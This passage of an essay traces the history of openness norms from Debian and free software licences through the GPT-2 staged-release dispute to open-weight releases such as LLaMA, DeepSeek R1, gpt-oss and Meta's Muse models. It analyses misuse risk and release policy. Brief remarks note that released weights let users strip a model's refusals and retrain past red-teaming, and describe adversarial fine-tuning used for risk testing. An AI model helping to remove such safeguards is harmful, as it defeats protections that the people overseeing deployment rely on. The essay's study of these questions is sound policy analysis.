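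One applicant wrote about watching one closed program after another lose support, leaving bugs that nobody could fix and data that nobody could read. Coleman argues that essays like this made the project's rules part of the applicant's own life story. She heard members complain about the delays and some of the technical questions, but never about having to write on philosophy, which most remembered enjoying.

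Debian members also refused on principle to judge what people did with their work. One developer said that writing free software meant giving up control over the recipient, including any right to demand "that the person not be a racist". When a Debian member suggested in 2003 that the project take part in an event of the World Social Forum, a left-wing gathering, most of those who replied objected that free software was the only belief all members had signed up to.

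In *Two Bits*, Kelty (2008) studied a wider circle that included entrepreneurs and lawyers. He thought they were united by a shared concern for the internet, which had let them find each other, and that taking part shaped their identity as creative and autonomous individuals. But he used "geek" to mean a way of thinking and working, not an identity.

Debian fits the definition of an identity commitment well. But it attracted people who already believed in free software, tested them on it, and was known as the strictest project of its kind. Machine learning researchers take no such test, and many of them may use free software simply because it's good and costs nothing.

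### Free tools and volunteer models

Free software licences reached machine learning through its everyday tools. Researchers at the Swiss institute Idiap released Torch, a library for building learning programs, in 2002. Scikit-learn, a collection of standard methods, began as a student's summer project in 2007, and its developers described it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2011. Google released TensorFlow, its library for training neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch, which was based on Torch, in 2017.

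All of these have permissive licences. Anyone can use them for any purpose, and nobody has to share what they build. Machine learning adopted Freedom 0 but mostly not copyleft, so companies could train closed models with free tools, much as computer makers had built closed products on X. A student who learns the field with these libraries encounters unrestricted use as normal and never has to argue for it.

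Some people wanted the models to be free as well. In July 2020, volunteers who met on the chat service Discord founded EleutherAI to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through an API. They published a large collection of training text, their code and a series of models. The largest, released in February 2022, had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The volunteers gave their own time, as Debian's had, but Google and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computers.

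### Why weights are not source code

The GNU Project and the Open Source Initiative both define source code as the form of a program that a programmer would prefer to modify. For a trained model, that form depends on the change. Someone who wants to alter a model's tone can fine-tune the weights. But someone who wants to find the source of a false claim in the model's output, or to rebuild the model without that error, needs the training data and the code that processed it, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

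Leading models also cost far more to rebuild than most programs do. Perens explained the success of open source by the fact that copying a program uses less than a penny's worth of electricity. Copying weights is cheap too, but few organisations can afford to train a leading model, whereas a programmer who edits the source code of a text editor can rebuild it on her own computer in minutes. For most people, the freedom to study and change a model is therefore limited to adjusting the one they were given. This also weakens the analogy between open models and public code when it is used to extend the claim that public code is safer because many people can check and repair it.

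A release of weights without data or code gives users only part of what Stallman wanted them to have. It still provides most of what misuse requires, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and remove its refusals.

### Licences that forbid harm

In September 2019 the writer Shanley Kane publicised a contract between the software company Chef and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, deleted code he had written for use with Chef's products, and software builds that depended on it began failing worldwide. The hosting site GitHub restored the code within hours under Chef's name. Ehmke (2020) writes in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* that these events led her to publish the Hippocratic License two days after Kane's post. The license lets people use a program for anything except violations of the Universal Declaration of Human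 Rights.

Perens replied in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work* that the licence was well-meant but wouldn't work, and again brought up the South African police. *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?* (Hunter, 2020) reports Perens's view that copyright law is the wrong place to punish unethical conduct, and that Ehmke should lobby for better laws. Perens (2019) gave a deeper reason in *The Vaccine License*, which discusses another licence. He wrote that good societies impose ethics collectively, through courts and governments, rather than letting individuals impose theirs on others.

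Ehmke answered that nations had agreed on the Declaration collectively, and that she was concerned with extreme abuses, not grey areas. She designed the licence to send disputes to arbitration because companies have every advantage in court. In a message that Weimer (2020) quoted in *Ethical open source licensing*, she also denied that the licence discriminates against any group or field. That may be true of the wording, but Freedom 0 covers use for any purpose, so the licence still conflicts with it.

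Kevin Fleming of the financial data company Bloomberg said that his firm had no wish to violate anyone's rights, but that banks couldn't take the legal risk of signing such a promise. Ehmke said she didn't want her software used by a bank that was afraid to make one.

*Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022) points out that the GPL sets conditions too, and argues that these are merely the ones that programmers of the 1980s were comfortable with. But the GPL's conditions apply to people who distribute a program, not to people who only run it. The argument therefore shows that free software licences aren't neutral about everything, but it doesn't show that they restrict use.

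Both sides also predict who would obey a licence that forbids harmful uses. blog.liw.fi's *stop evil* predicts that powerful wrongdoers will ignore the licence while decent people spend time and effort complying. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, by the researcher David Gray Widder, accepts that anonymous makers of fake pornography might not care about a licence, but says that corporate lawyers do. Widder compares licences to security measures, which don't stop every attack but make some less likely or more expensive. That is the right test of a licence's effect on misuse risk, but The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* notes that few projects have adopted such licences, so there is little experience to judge by.

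Ehmke and an ally ran for the Open Source Initiative's board in 2020 and lost, with support from 35 per cent of the voters. Eric Raymond, a co-founder of the Initiative, accused her movement of attacking the best features of the open-source subculture, and was banned from the Initiative's mailing list for personal attacks on her. Like Raymond, Ehmke saw more at stake than licence terms. She told Hunter that her side was an "existential threat to a lot of people's worldviews".

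Restrictions on use were more successful in machine learning than in free software. In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released the language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, which listed 13 forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion came out a month later under a similar licence. Anyone who distributed either model, or a modified version, had to pass on the restrictions too. The drafters borrowed this mechanism from copyleft and used it to limit what people could do with the models.

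These licences partly answer the objection that harmful uses are a matter for the law. BLOOM's licence, for example, forbids using the model to interpret medical results, which the model might do badly without anyone committing a crime. Stallman's alternative of choosing which functions to write is also harder to apply to a general language model, because nobody writes its abilities one at a time. But enforcement is still a problem, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. Stable Diffusion's licence forbade using the model to harass people, but people still used it to make fake sexual images of others.

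Meta's licence for Llama 2, a language model it released in July 2023, combined safety rules with commercial restrictions. An attached policy banned uses such as warfare and fraud. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve competing language models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an earlier Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised, but it couldn't withdraw the researchers' copy. The same month it allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama for national security. A developer that writes its own list of forbidden uses can also decide who is exempt. Stallman objected to developers having this kind of power over users.

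### Who may call a model open

The Open Source Initiative disputed Meta's description of Llama as open source. In October 2024, the Initiative published a definition of open source AI. It keeps the free software movement's Freedom 0, so anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. The definition also requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

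Critics in the free software world thought the Initiative had conceded too much by not requiring the data itself, since nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without it. The Initiative replied that privacy and copyright law often forbid sharing data, and that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a niche. Meta, by contrast, objected that no single definition could fit such fast-changing technology.

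When the Open Source Initiative tested its criteria, EleutherAI's Pythia models passed and Llama 2 failed. BLOOM would have passed with a different licence. Its makers had documented their data and published their code, but the licence restricted how the model could be used, to try to prevent harm.

Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued more broadly in a 2023 paper, *Open (For Business)*, that large companies use "open" as a marketing word, borrowing the good name of free software for models that outsiders can't rebuild and that still depend on a few firms for computing power. They said free libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow also help the companies that made them, because outsiders learn those companies' tools and do work that fits easily into their products. They added that companies invoke openness when lobbying against regulation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted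 in 2024, has since given the word legal value by exempting some open-source models from part of its documentation rules.

Widder, West and Whittaker granted that open models can bring transparency and reuse, but denied that this alone makes the industry less concentrated. Defenders of partial openness can reply that the benefits are real even when a company has commercial motives for calling its model "open". For example, a hospital can download Meta's Llama and run it without sending patient records to anyone.

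Weights that fail the Open Source Initiative's definition are as easy to misuse as weights that meet it, so whether Llama is called "open source" doesn't affect its risk. The label can lead people to overestimate the model's benefits, for example by assuming that they can inspect and rebuild it when its makers haven't released enough material for that.

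## GPT-2 and the first dispute over withholding a model

The first big argument about whether fear of misuse could justify an exception to the openness norm began in February 2019, when the AI laboratory OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to release most of it. The decision angered people partly because of the laboratory's name and history.

### OpenAI's promise and its exception

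OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other donors. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, it also promised to "openly share our plans and capabilities", according to Fortune (2026).

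Musk also presented openness as a safety measure. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a superpower. Anyone who accepted this argument had a reason, even before examining a model, to think it would be more dangerous withheld than released.

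OpenAI qualified its promise in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI said that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It didn't specify how serious a concern had to be, or who would judge. But OpenAI had put the exception in writing nearly a year before it announced GPT-2, so it didn't invent the exception to justify withholding that model.

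### What GPT-2 could do and when OpenAI released it

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports record scores on several tests of text prediction, though the model was not trained specifically for them. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model continued with a coherent news story. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

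OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake content, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the larger models' weights, the training code and the data. It knew that other groups could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first, to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was the right one.

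In February OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | OpenAI published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners got the two larger versions |
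| August | 774 million | OpenAI published a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI released the full model's weights and code |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The November date comes from Synced (2019).)

When OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2, it judged that version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and pointed out that many groups could already train something similar. This was an early use of the idea of marginal risk, although OpenAI did not quantify the risk.

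### What OpenAI and its partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, researchers at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed the model's writing. In one group, 72 per cent judged its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the model's better samples, as a propagandist presumably would. In August, OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

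By November OpenAI was using another Cornell survey as a reason to release the full model. Readers had rated the credibility of the text out of ten, giving 6.07 to the 355-million version, 6.72 to the 774-million version and 6.91 to the full model. The small gain in the last step made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The August and November conclusions are compatible, since the first comparison was with human journalists and the second was with a model already online. But across both steps the score rose by 0.84, more than four times the rise in the last step alone.

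Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The models could then produce propaganda for each. The experiment showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had tried or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and a detector misclassified 5 per cent of each kind, it would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged articles would therefore be human-written.

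After nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for using it that way and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

### The objections

In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI had published a list of general dangers without anything close to a rigorous risk assessment. It also objected that a few journalists had been able to try the full model while independent researchers could not. One headline that followed was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academics full access, because they couldn't otherwise study the risks or look for remedies.

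It also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. With GPT-2 there was no repair to wait for, because no company could fix society's vulnerability to fake news. In February OpenAI had also set no date for publishing, though the later stages of the release addressed that complaint.

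Other critics thought OpenAI was keeping the model secret to generate hype. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote that much of the academic language-processing community held this view and saw nothing special in the model. He didn't name any of these critics. Giving journalists early access fits both this motive and a sincere wish to warn the public, and it would have brought OpenAI publicity either way.

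The objection that withholding GPT-2 would harm academic work was more concrete. Google had released its language model BERT in full the year before, and other researchers had built a great deal on it. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, feared in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end a culture that let anyone check and extend published results. The EFF expected large companies to follow, since they already had commercial reasons for secrecy and shared their work mainly because the research culture rewarded it.

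Zhang also argued that tools of deception lose their power once everyone knows about them, though he accepted that governments must restrict access to destructive things such as uranium. Stalin's doctored photographs worked because few people knew that photographs could be doctored, while Photoshop had done little damage in thirty years of general use. But awareness protects people better against a single convincing fake than against a flood of spam. People also don't need a copy of a tool to know about it, so a public demonstration of GPT-2 would have spread awareness without the release of the model.

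Zhang also wrote that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. He said the model's unselected output had similar flaws, but Alec Radford, one of the model's makers, told him he had linked to the wrong samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the right ones were much closer to the selected stories, but he kept his conclusion. Keeping it could be a sign of asymmetric scrutiny, but the Photoshop argument didn't depend on the samples, so he may have had enough other reasons.

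The EFF demanded a rigorous assessment from OpenAI but offered none for its own claim that withholding would only increase the risks. The EFF's preference for sharing may justify putting the burden of proof on OpenAI, but that preference isn't evidence that the model was safe.

### The defences

Howard worked on open tools and had helped develop the techniques behind such models, but he was sure that people would use GPT-2 maliciously. He estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000, including trial and error, and take at least a couple of months. The delay would let people prepare. In computer security, releasing an attack before anyone can prepare for it can do enormous damage, and Howard didn't want that to become normal in AI.

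On the other hand, Howard thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily find $100,000. Those who couldn't afford a copy were mostly small organisations that might have helped with defence. Withholding the model would therefore delay such an attacker only briefly while keeping many defenders out for longer. When asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard said he didn't know. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe later built a general framework around his question of whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

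The law professor Rebecca Crootof defended the experiment in the article that the Center for a New American Security supported. She wrote that OpenAI had described the model's abilities, listed what it was keeping back and shared the larger versions with partners, so outsiders could judge its reasons. She acknowledged that a developer might exaggerate a danger to excuse self-interested secrecy, but thought that openness about a model's abilities and the reasons for withholding it would help expose this. Such openness helps less when outsiders can't run the model to check the description.

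OpenAI had commercial interests at the time, and in March 2019 it created a profit-making arm to raise money from investors. But it wouldn't have published GPT-2's weights that November if it had meant to keep the model as a product.

### One student withholds a copy and two release one

Connor Leahy, a student, spent about 200 hours trying to reproduce the full model, using computers Google lent him for free and up to €800 of his own money. He announced that he would release the result on 1 July 2019, explained his reasons at length, and asked people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects the documents, recounts what followed.

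Jack Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with Leahy for an hour. They told him more about possible dangers, but he still meant to publish. He gave up the plan after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy decided that somebody would one day build something very dangerous, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then, even concerns that turned out to be wrong. He still didn't think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous.

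Leahy's copy was weaker than the smallest version that OpenAI had released, so withholding it prevented no harm. Some readers of the forum post suspected that he had enjoyed the attention of important people or wanted a place in history. The post's author replied that Leahy had kept to his plan after the friendly call with OpenAI, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Leahy supported restraint even though he doubted that this model was a threat, whereas others often treated the two questions as one. By 2020 he had moved away from withholding and helped found EleutherAI, which set out to reproduce GPT-3.

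By contrast, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, put the weights of a full-size model online. They trained it soon after OpenAI's August release, using about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. It did about as well as GPT-2 on most tests of text prediction. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that if they could do it, so could an overwhelming number of others, and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Cohen also told MIT Technology Review that withholding models slowed work on countermeasures.

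The Brown students made a good case that OpenAI couldn't keep the capability scarce. Their argument applied less well to petty criminals, who were unlikely to have $50,000 of free computing or the patience to assemble the data. Many people could build such a model, but the students' own release gave petty criminals access too, because anyone could download it.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some followed OpenAI's example for a time. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote and detected fake news, at first kept their large versions private, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model because others of that size were already public. Clark (2024), who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* that withholding the model probably caused more replications than a normal release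 would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention this possible drawback, though nobody can check whether it occurred.

### What the lack of misuse can show

Little misuse is known to have followed, even after OpenAI released the full model. Perhaps OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, the delay gave people time to prepare, or the model was too weak to be worth misusing.

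A lack of reports is also weak evidence against misuse when misuse is hard to see. Suppose someone put the chance of widespread misuse at 20 per cent and thought observers would notice it half the time. They would expect to hear nothing in 90 per cent of cases. Hearing nothing should nearly halve their estimate, to about 11 per cent, but would not rule widespread misuse out.

The idea that the delay prevented harm has the least support. If the delay helped by giving people time to build defences, a working defence should have existed by November, but OpenAI's detector fell well short of OpenAI's own requirement. The public had perhaps become more sceptical, but OpenAI didn't measure that. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy had been available since late summer, so the last part of the delay held back very little.

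Clark's account gives more support to the idea that the model was too weak. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems, much later and with less effect than he and his colleagues had expected. They had imagined an attacker as skilled and well funded as themselves, but abuse grew when simple interfaces let anyone use the models. OpenAI had also failed to foresee people mass-producing poor articles for advertising money, which Clark thought was probably the most disruptive use of language models.

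If the model was too weak, the warning about this particular model was exaggerated, at least in hindsight. Altman (2026) took that view in *Our principles*, calling the concern "a misplaced worry" while crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. He was judging seven years later, and the lesson he drew favours his company's way of doing business. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger doesn't appear, and this one delayed other researchers by nine months at most.

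OpenAI can fairly be blamed for the quality of its forecast. It gave no probability, no date and no threshold for serious harm, so nobody can score the forecast. It had also run an experiment on fake news but none on impersonation, which Clark regretted. The EFF and Zhang gave no probabilities either, so the outcome doesn't vindicate them as forecasters, although Zhang was right that this model was too weak to do much damage.

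The case also provides little evidence about later models. Clark estimated that training a GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, which suggests that withholding such a model can only delay others from building one. But GPT-2's harmlessness is no evidence that a model that can find and exploit software flaws would also be harmless. People who cite GPT-2 as proof that warnings are always overblown are generalizing from one forecast.

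### Attempts to agree on rules

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, took up the question within weeks. In early March 2019 it and OpenAI held a dinner where researchers played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish risky breakthroughs. One of these was a system that found software vulnerabilities automatically. Afterwards the organisers surveyed 20 AI researchers. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports that the researchers split into three camps. One thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another saw a use for pre-publication review, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

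The organisers called the sample unscientific, and a much larger group of researchers answered a survey on pre-publication review later that year. In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose possible harms in their papers, laboratories to consider harms earlier in a project, and conferences to review them separately from technical merit. The recommendations were voluntary and didn't lead to the common rules the dinner guests had wanted, so each laboratory continued to decide for itself.

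In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (July 2019), Ovadya and Whittlestone offered a way to make the argument less polarised. They pointed out that a laboratory can vary what it releases, when, and to whom. It can publish a paper without a model, wait until another group has published the same thing, or give access only to people it has checked. They also distinguished ways research can help an attacker. A finished voice-cloning program helps someone with no skills, while a trained model or detailed data helps someone with a little skill. Drawing attention to voice cloning may itself give a fraudster the idea. This creates a dilemma for anyone who issues a warning, because public alarm may also be what persuades telephone companies to build defences.

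Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that a capability becomes harmful in steps. Attackers must hear of it, manage to use it, and find it rewarding enough to continue. A tool that nobody has misused yet may still be unsafe, because one convenient app could bring it into mass use. Face2Face, a program for changing the expressions on a filmed face, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, partly because its makers hadn't shared the code. By contrast, Hagendorff (2019) observed in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that while laboratories were withholding their largest models, websites such as Talk to Transformer let anyone generate text with a few clicks.

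Ovadya and Whittlestone took no position on how much to withhold. They recommended holding regular workshops, paying experts to assess research, and creating shared systems for vetting people who ask for access, since researchers at the time often checked strangers by searching for them on Google. Staged and selective release became common, but the shared institutions mostly did not, and in 2026 companies such as Anthropic and Z.ai still did their own vetting.

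They also wanted authors to assess the effects of their own papers, as a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht had proposed in 2018. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference tried this by requiring every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible harms, though theoretical papers could say that this didn't apply. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on those grounds.

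Four rejections could mean that nearly all the papers were harmless, or that reviewers with no training in misuse rarely recognised dangers or were reluctant to raise them. Ethical concerns also include issues such as consent and privacy, so the number doesn't show how many papers were too dangerous to publish. Rejection also couldn't keep a paper secret if its author had already posted it as a preprint.

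In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a question in its new checklist. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, or answer "no" and explain why. A later version added a question about safeguards for releasing high-risk models or data. This is closer to the issue in the GPT-2 dispute, but the checklist applies only to people who submit a paper, and a company can release a model without submitting one.

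## From LLaMA to GLM-5.3: how release decisions changed

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, but it didn't release the weights of its successor, GPT-3. When it offered GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not releasing the model: sales would pay for its research, few outsiders had the hardware to run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. Developers have often given commercial and safety reasons together since then, so it's hard to tell how much each one mattered.

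### Companies stop explaining how they build models

OpenAI had at least described GPT-3 in a long paper, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past, because it made no sense to open-source something that would become extremely powerful. Executives seldom rank their reasons publicly, and he had little to gain by putting competition, the less flattering reason, ahead of safety.

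Secrecy can also make a model harder to use safely. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected at the time that people can't tell where a model shouldn't be used unless they know what biases its training data contains.

In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, now made researchers wait six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former researchers, and one said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. Managers reportedly stopped one paper because it made Google's Gemini model look worse than GPT-4, and another because it exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT and might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the laboratory denied that it blocks security research,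 and Google said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

By this account, a paper's commercial value determined whether its publication was delayed, so a harmless but profitable idea would be held back longer than a dangerous one that no competitor wanted. Technology firms had originally let researchers publish because they couldn't hire them otherwise. Once a good method could be worth billions to a competitor, letting them publish probably looked less attractive.

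Academics at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models' data, training and use. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. The academics had changed the criteria and added companies, so the drop doesn't only reflect changes in companies' behaviour. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 although anyone could download its Llama models, which shows that a company can release its weights and still disclose little about how it made them.

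### LLaMA leaks and Meta opens its successor

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and published a detailed paper. At first it gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and only for non-commercial use. Meta said it wanted people without large computers to be able to study problems such as bias, and that it had restricted access to prevent misuse.

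About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept spreading, and hobbyists were soon running it on laptops. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before it shared the model.

In July Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Zuckerberg argued that open software is safer because more people can look for problems and fix them. No known disaster had occurred in the months since the leak, but that was weak evidence of safety, for the same reasons as after GPT-2. Meta had also asked more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, to attack the model before release. But they mostly attacked the version Meta meant to ship, and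 someone with the weights could retrain it.

### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's return to open weights

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence with almost no conditions, together with a paper on the training method. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed.

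DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his policy in an interview the year before. He thought secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead in a fast-moving technology, that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, and that giving work away earned respect and attracted talented people. A hedge fund that Liang also founded paid for the research, so DeepSeek had less need than most laboratories to make money from the model. The first R1 paper contained little about misuse. After reviewers commented, DeepSeek added safety information to the revised version that *Nature* published in September, but the weights had been public for eight months by then.

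Within two weeks of R1's release, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and added that not all his colleagues agreed. The competition had changed, but Altman had no new evidence that open models were harmless. R1 still gave him one legitimate reason to reconsider, because a second open model of similar ability adds less risk than the first.

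OpenAI planned to release an open model that summer. In July Altman postponed it for more safety tests, pointing out that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI then fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields.

The gap was small in biology, where Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Zhang also reports that Chinese open models did about equally well and that the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. It released the model in two sizes on 5 August 2025.

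That conclusion depended on how good the other open models already were, and several releases that each add a little can together add a lot. The test was still much more demanding than earlier ones for open models, because OpenAI measured what a hostile user could do with the weights.

OpenAI said it wanted to let people run AI on their own machines and to offer an open alternative built in the United States on democratic values. It also stood to win customers, because banks and governments that won't send data to an outside service had been turning to Chinese models. Two days after releasing the open model, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept it closed.

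### How companies profit from free models and from closed ones

Lambert includes investors and large companies in his list of people who want open models. He says the companies want to "commoditize their complements", an old phrase from the software business. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other or can pay more for it.

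A firm that sells chips or rents out computers gains when someone gives away a good model, and may find it worthwhile to fund a free model itself. Suppose a company will pay up to $10,000 a month for an automated assistant, which needs a model and rented computers to run it. If the model's owner charges $6,000, at most $4,000 is left for the computers. If the model is free, the company can spend up to the full $10,000 on computers, and smaller customers who couldn't afford the $6,000 may also start renting them.

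When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg openly gave business reasons for sharing it. He wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models. Meta earned its money from advertising and needed good models for its own products, so it lost few sales by sharing them, and outsiders' improvements could lower its costs. He also complained that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way.

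A developer that makes its money from a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. If it publishes them, any hosting company can offer the same model without having paid for the training, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the computers. An API lets the developer charge for every request as well as police misuse, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a sincere safety policy from a plan to protect revenue. The difference becomes visible when a company turns down sales for safety reasons, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

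Some developers compromise by releasing a model's weights but restricting large commercial hosts. Lambert notes that hosting services with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to offer Meta's Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This condition keeps the weights free for most people while preventing large competitors from profiting from them without an agreement. It doesn't reduce misuse, because it applies only to large hosting businesses.

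### Meta keeps its best models

Meta's release policy changed as it spent more on AI. In July 2025, when Meta was already hiring researchers at enormous salaries, Zuckerberg announced that it was pursuing superintelligence and would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's new superintelligence group released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy, after a multibillion-dollar overhaul of its AI work. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

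Muse Spark is unlikely to have been kept closed because it was exceptionally dangerous. *Life After Llama* reported that it led on some tests of health knowledge and image understanding but trailed its rivals in programming and in carrying out long tasks. Those two skills matter most for cyberattacks. A wish to earn back the investment is a better explanation.

Meta returned to open weights in October. On Monday the 12th, it released its strongest model, Muse Wonder, as a closed model. Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping it closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a weaker model with 816 billion weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) advertised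 that people could run the model on desktop computers, though this takes several expensive ones. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk rules (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

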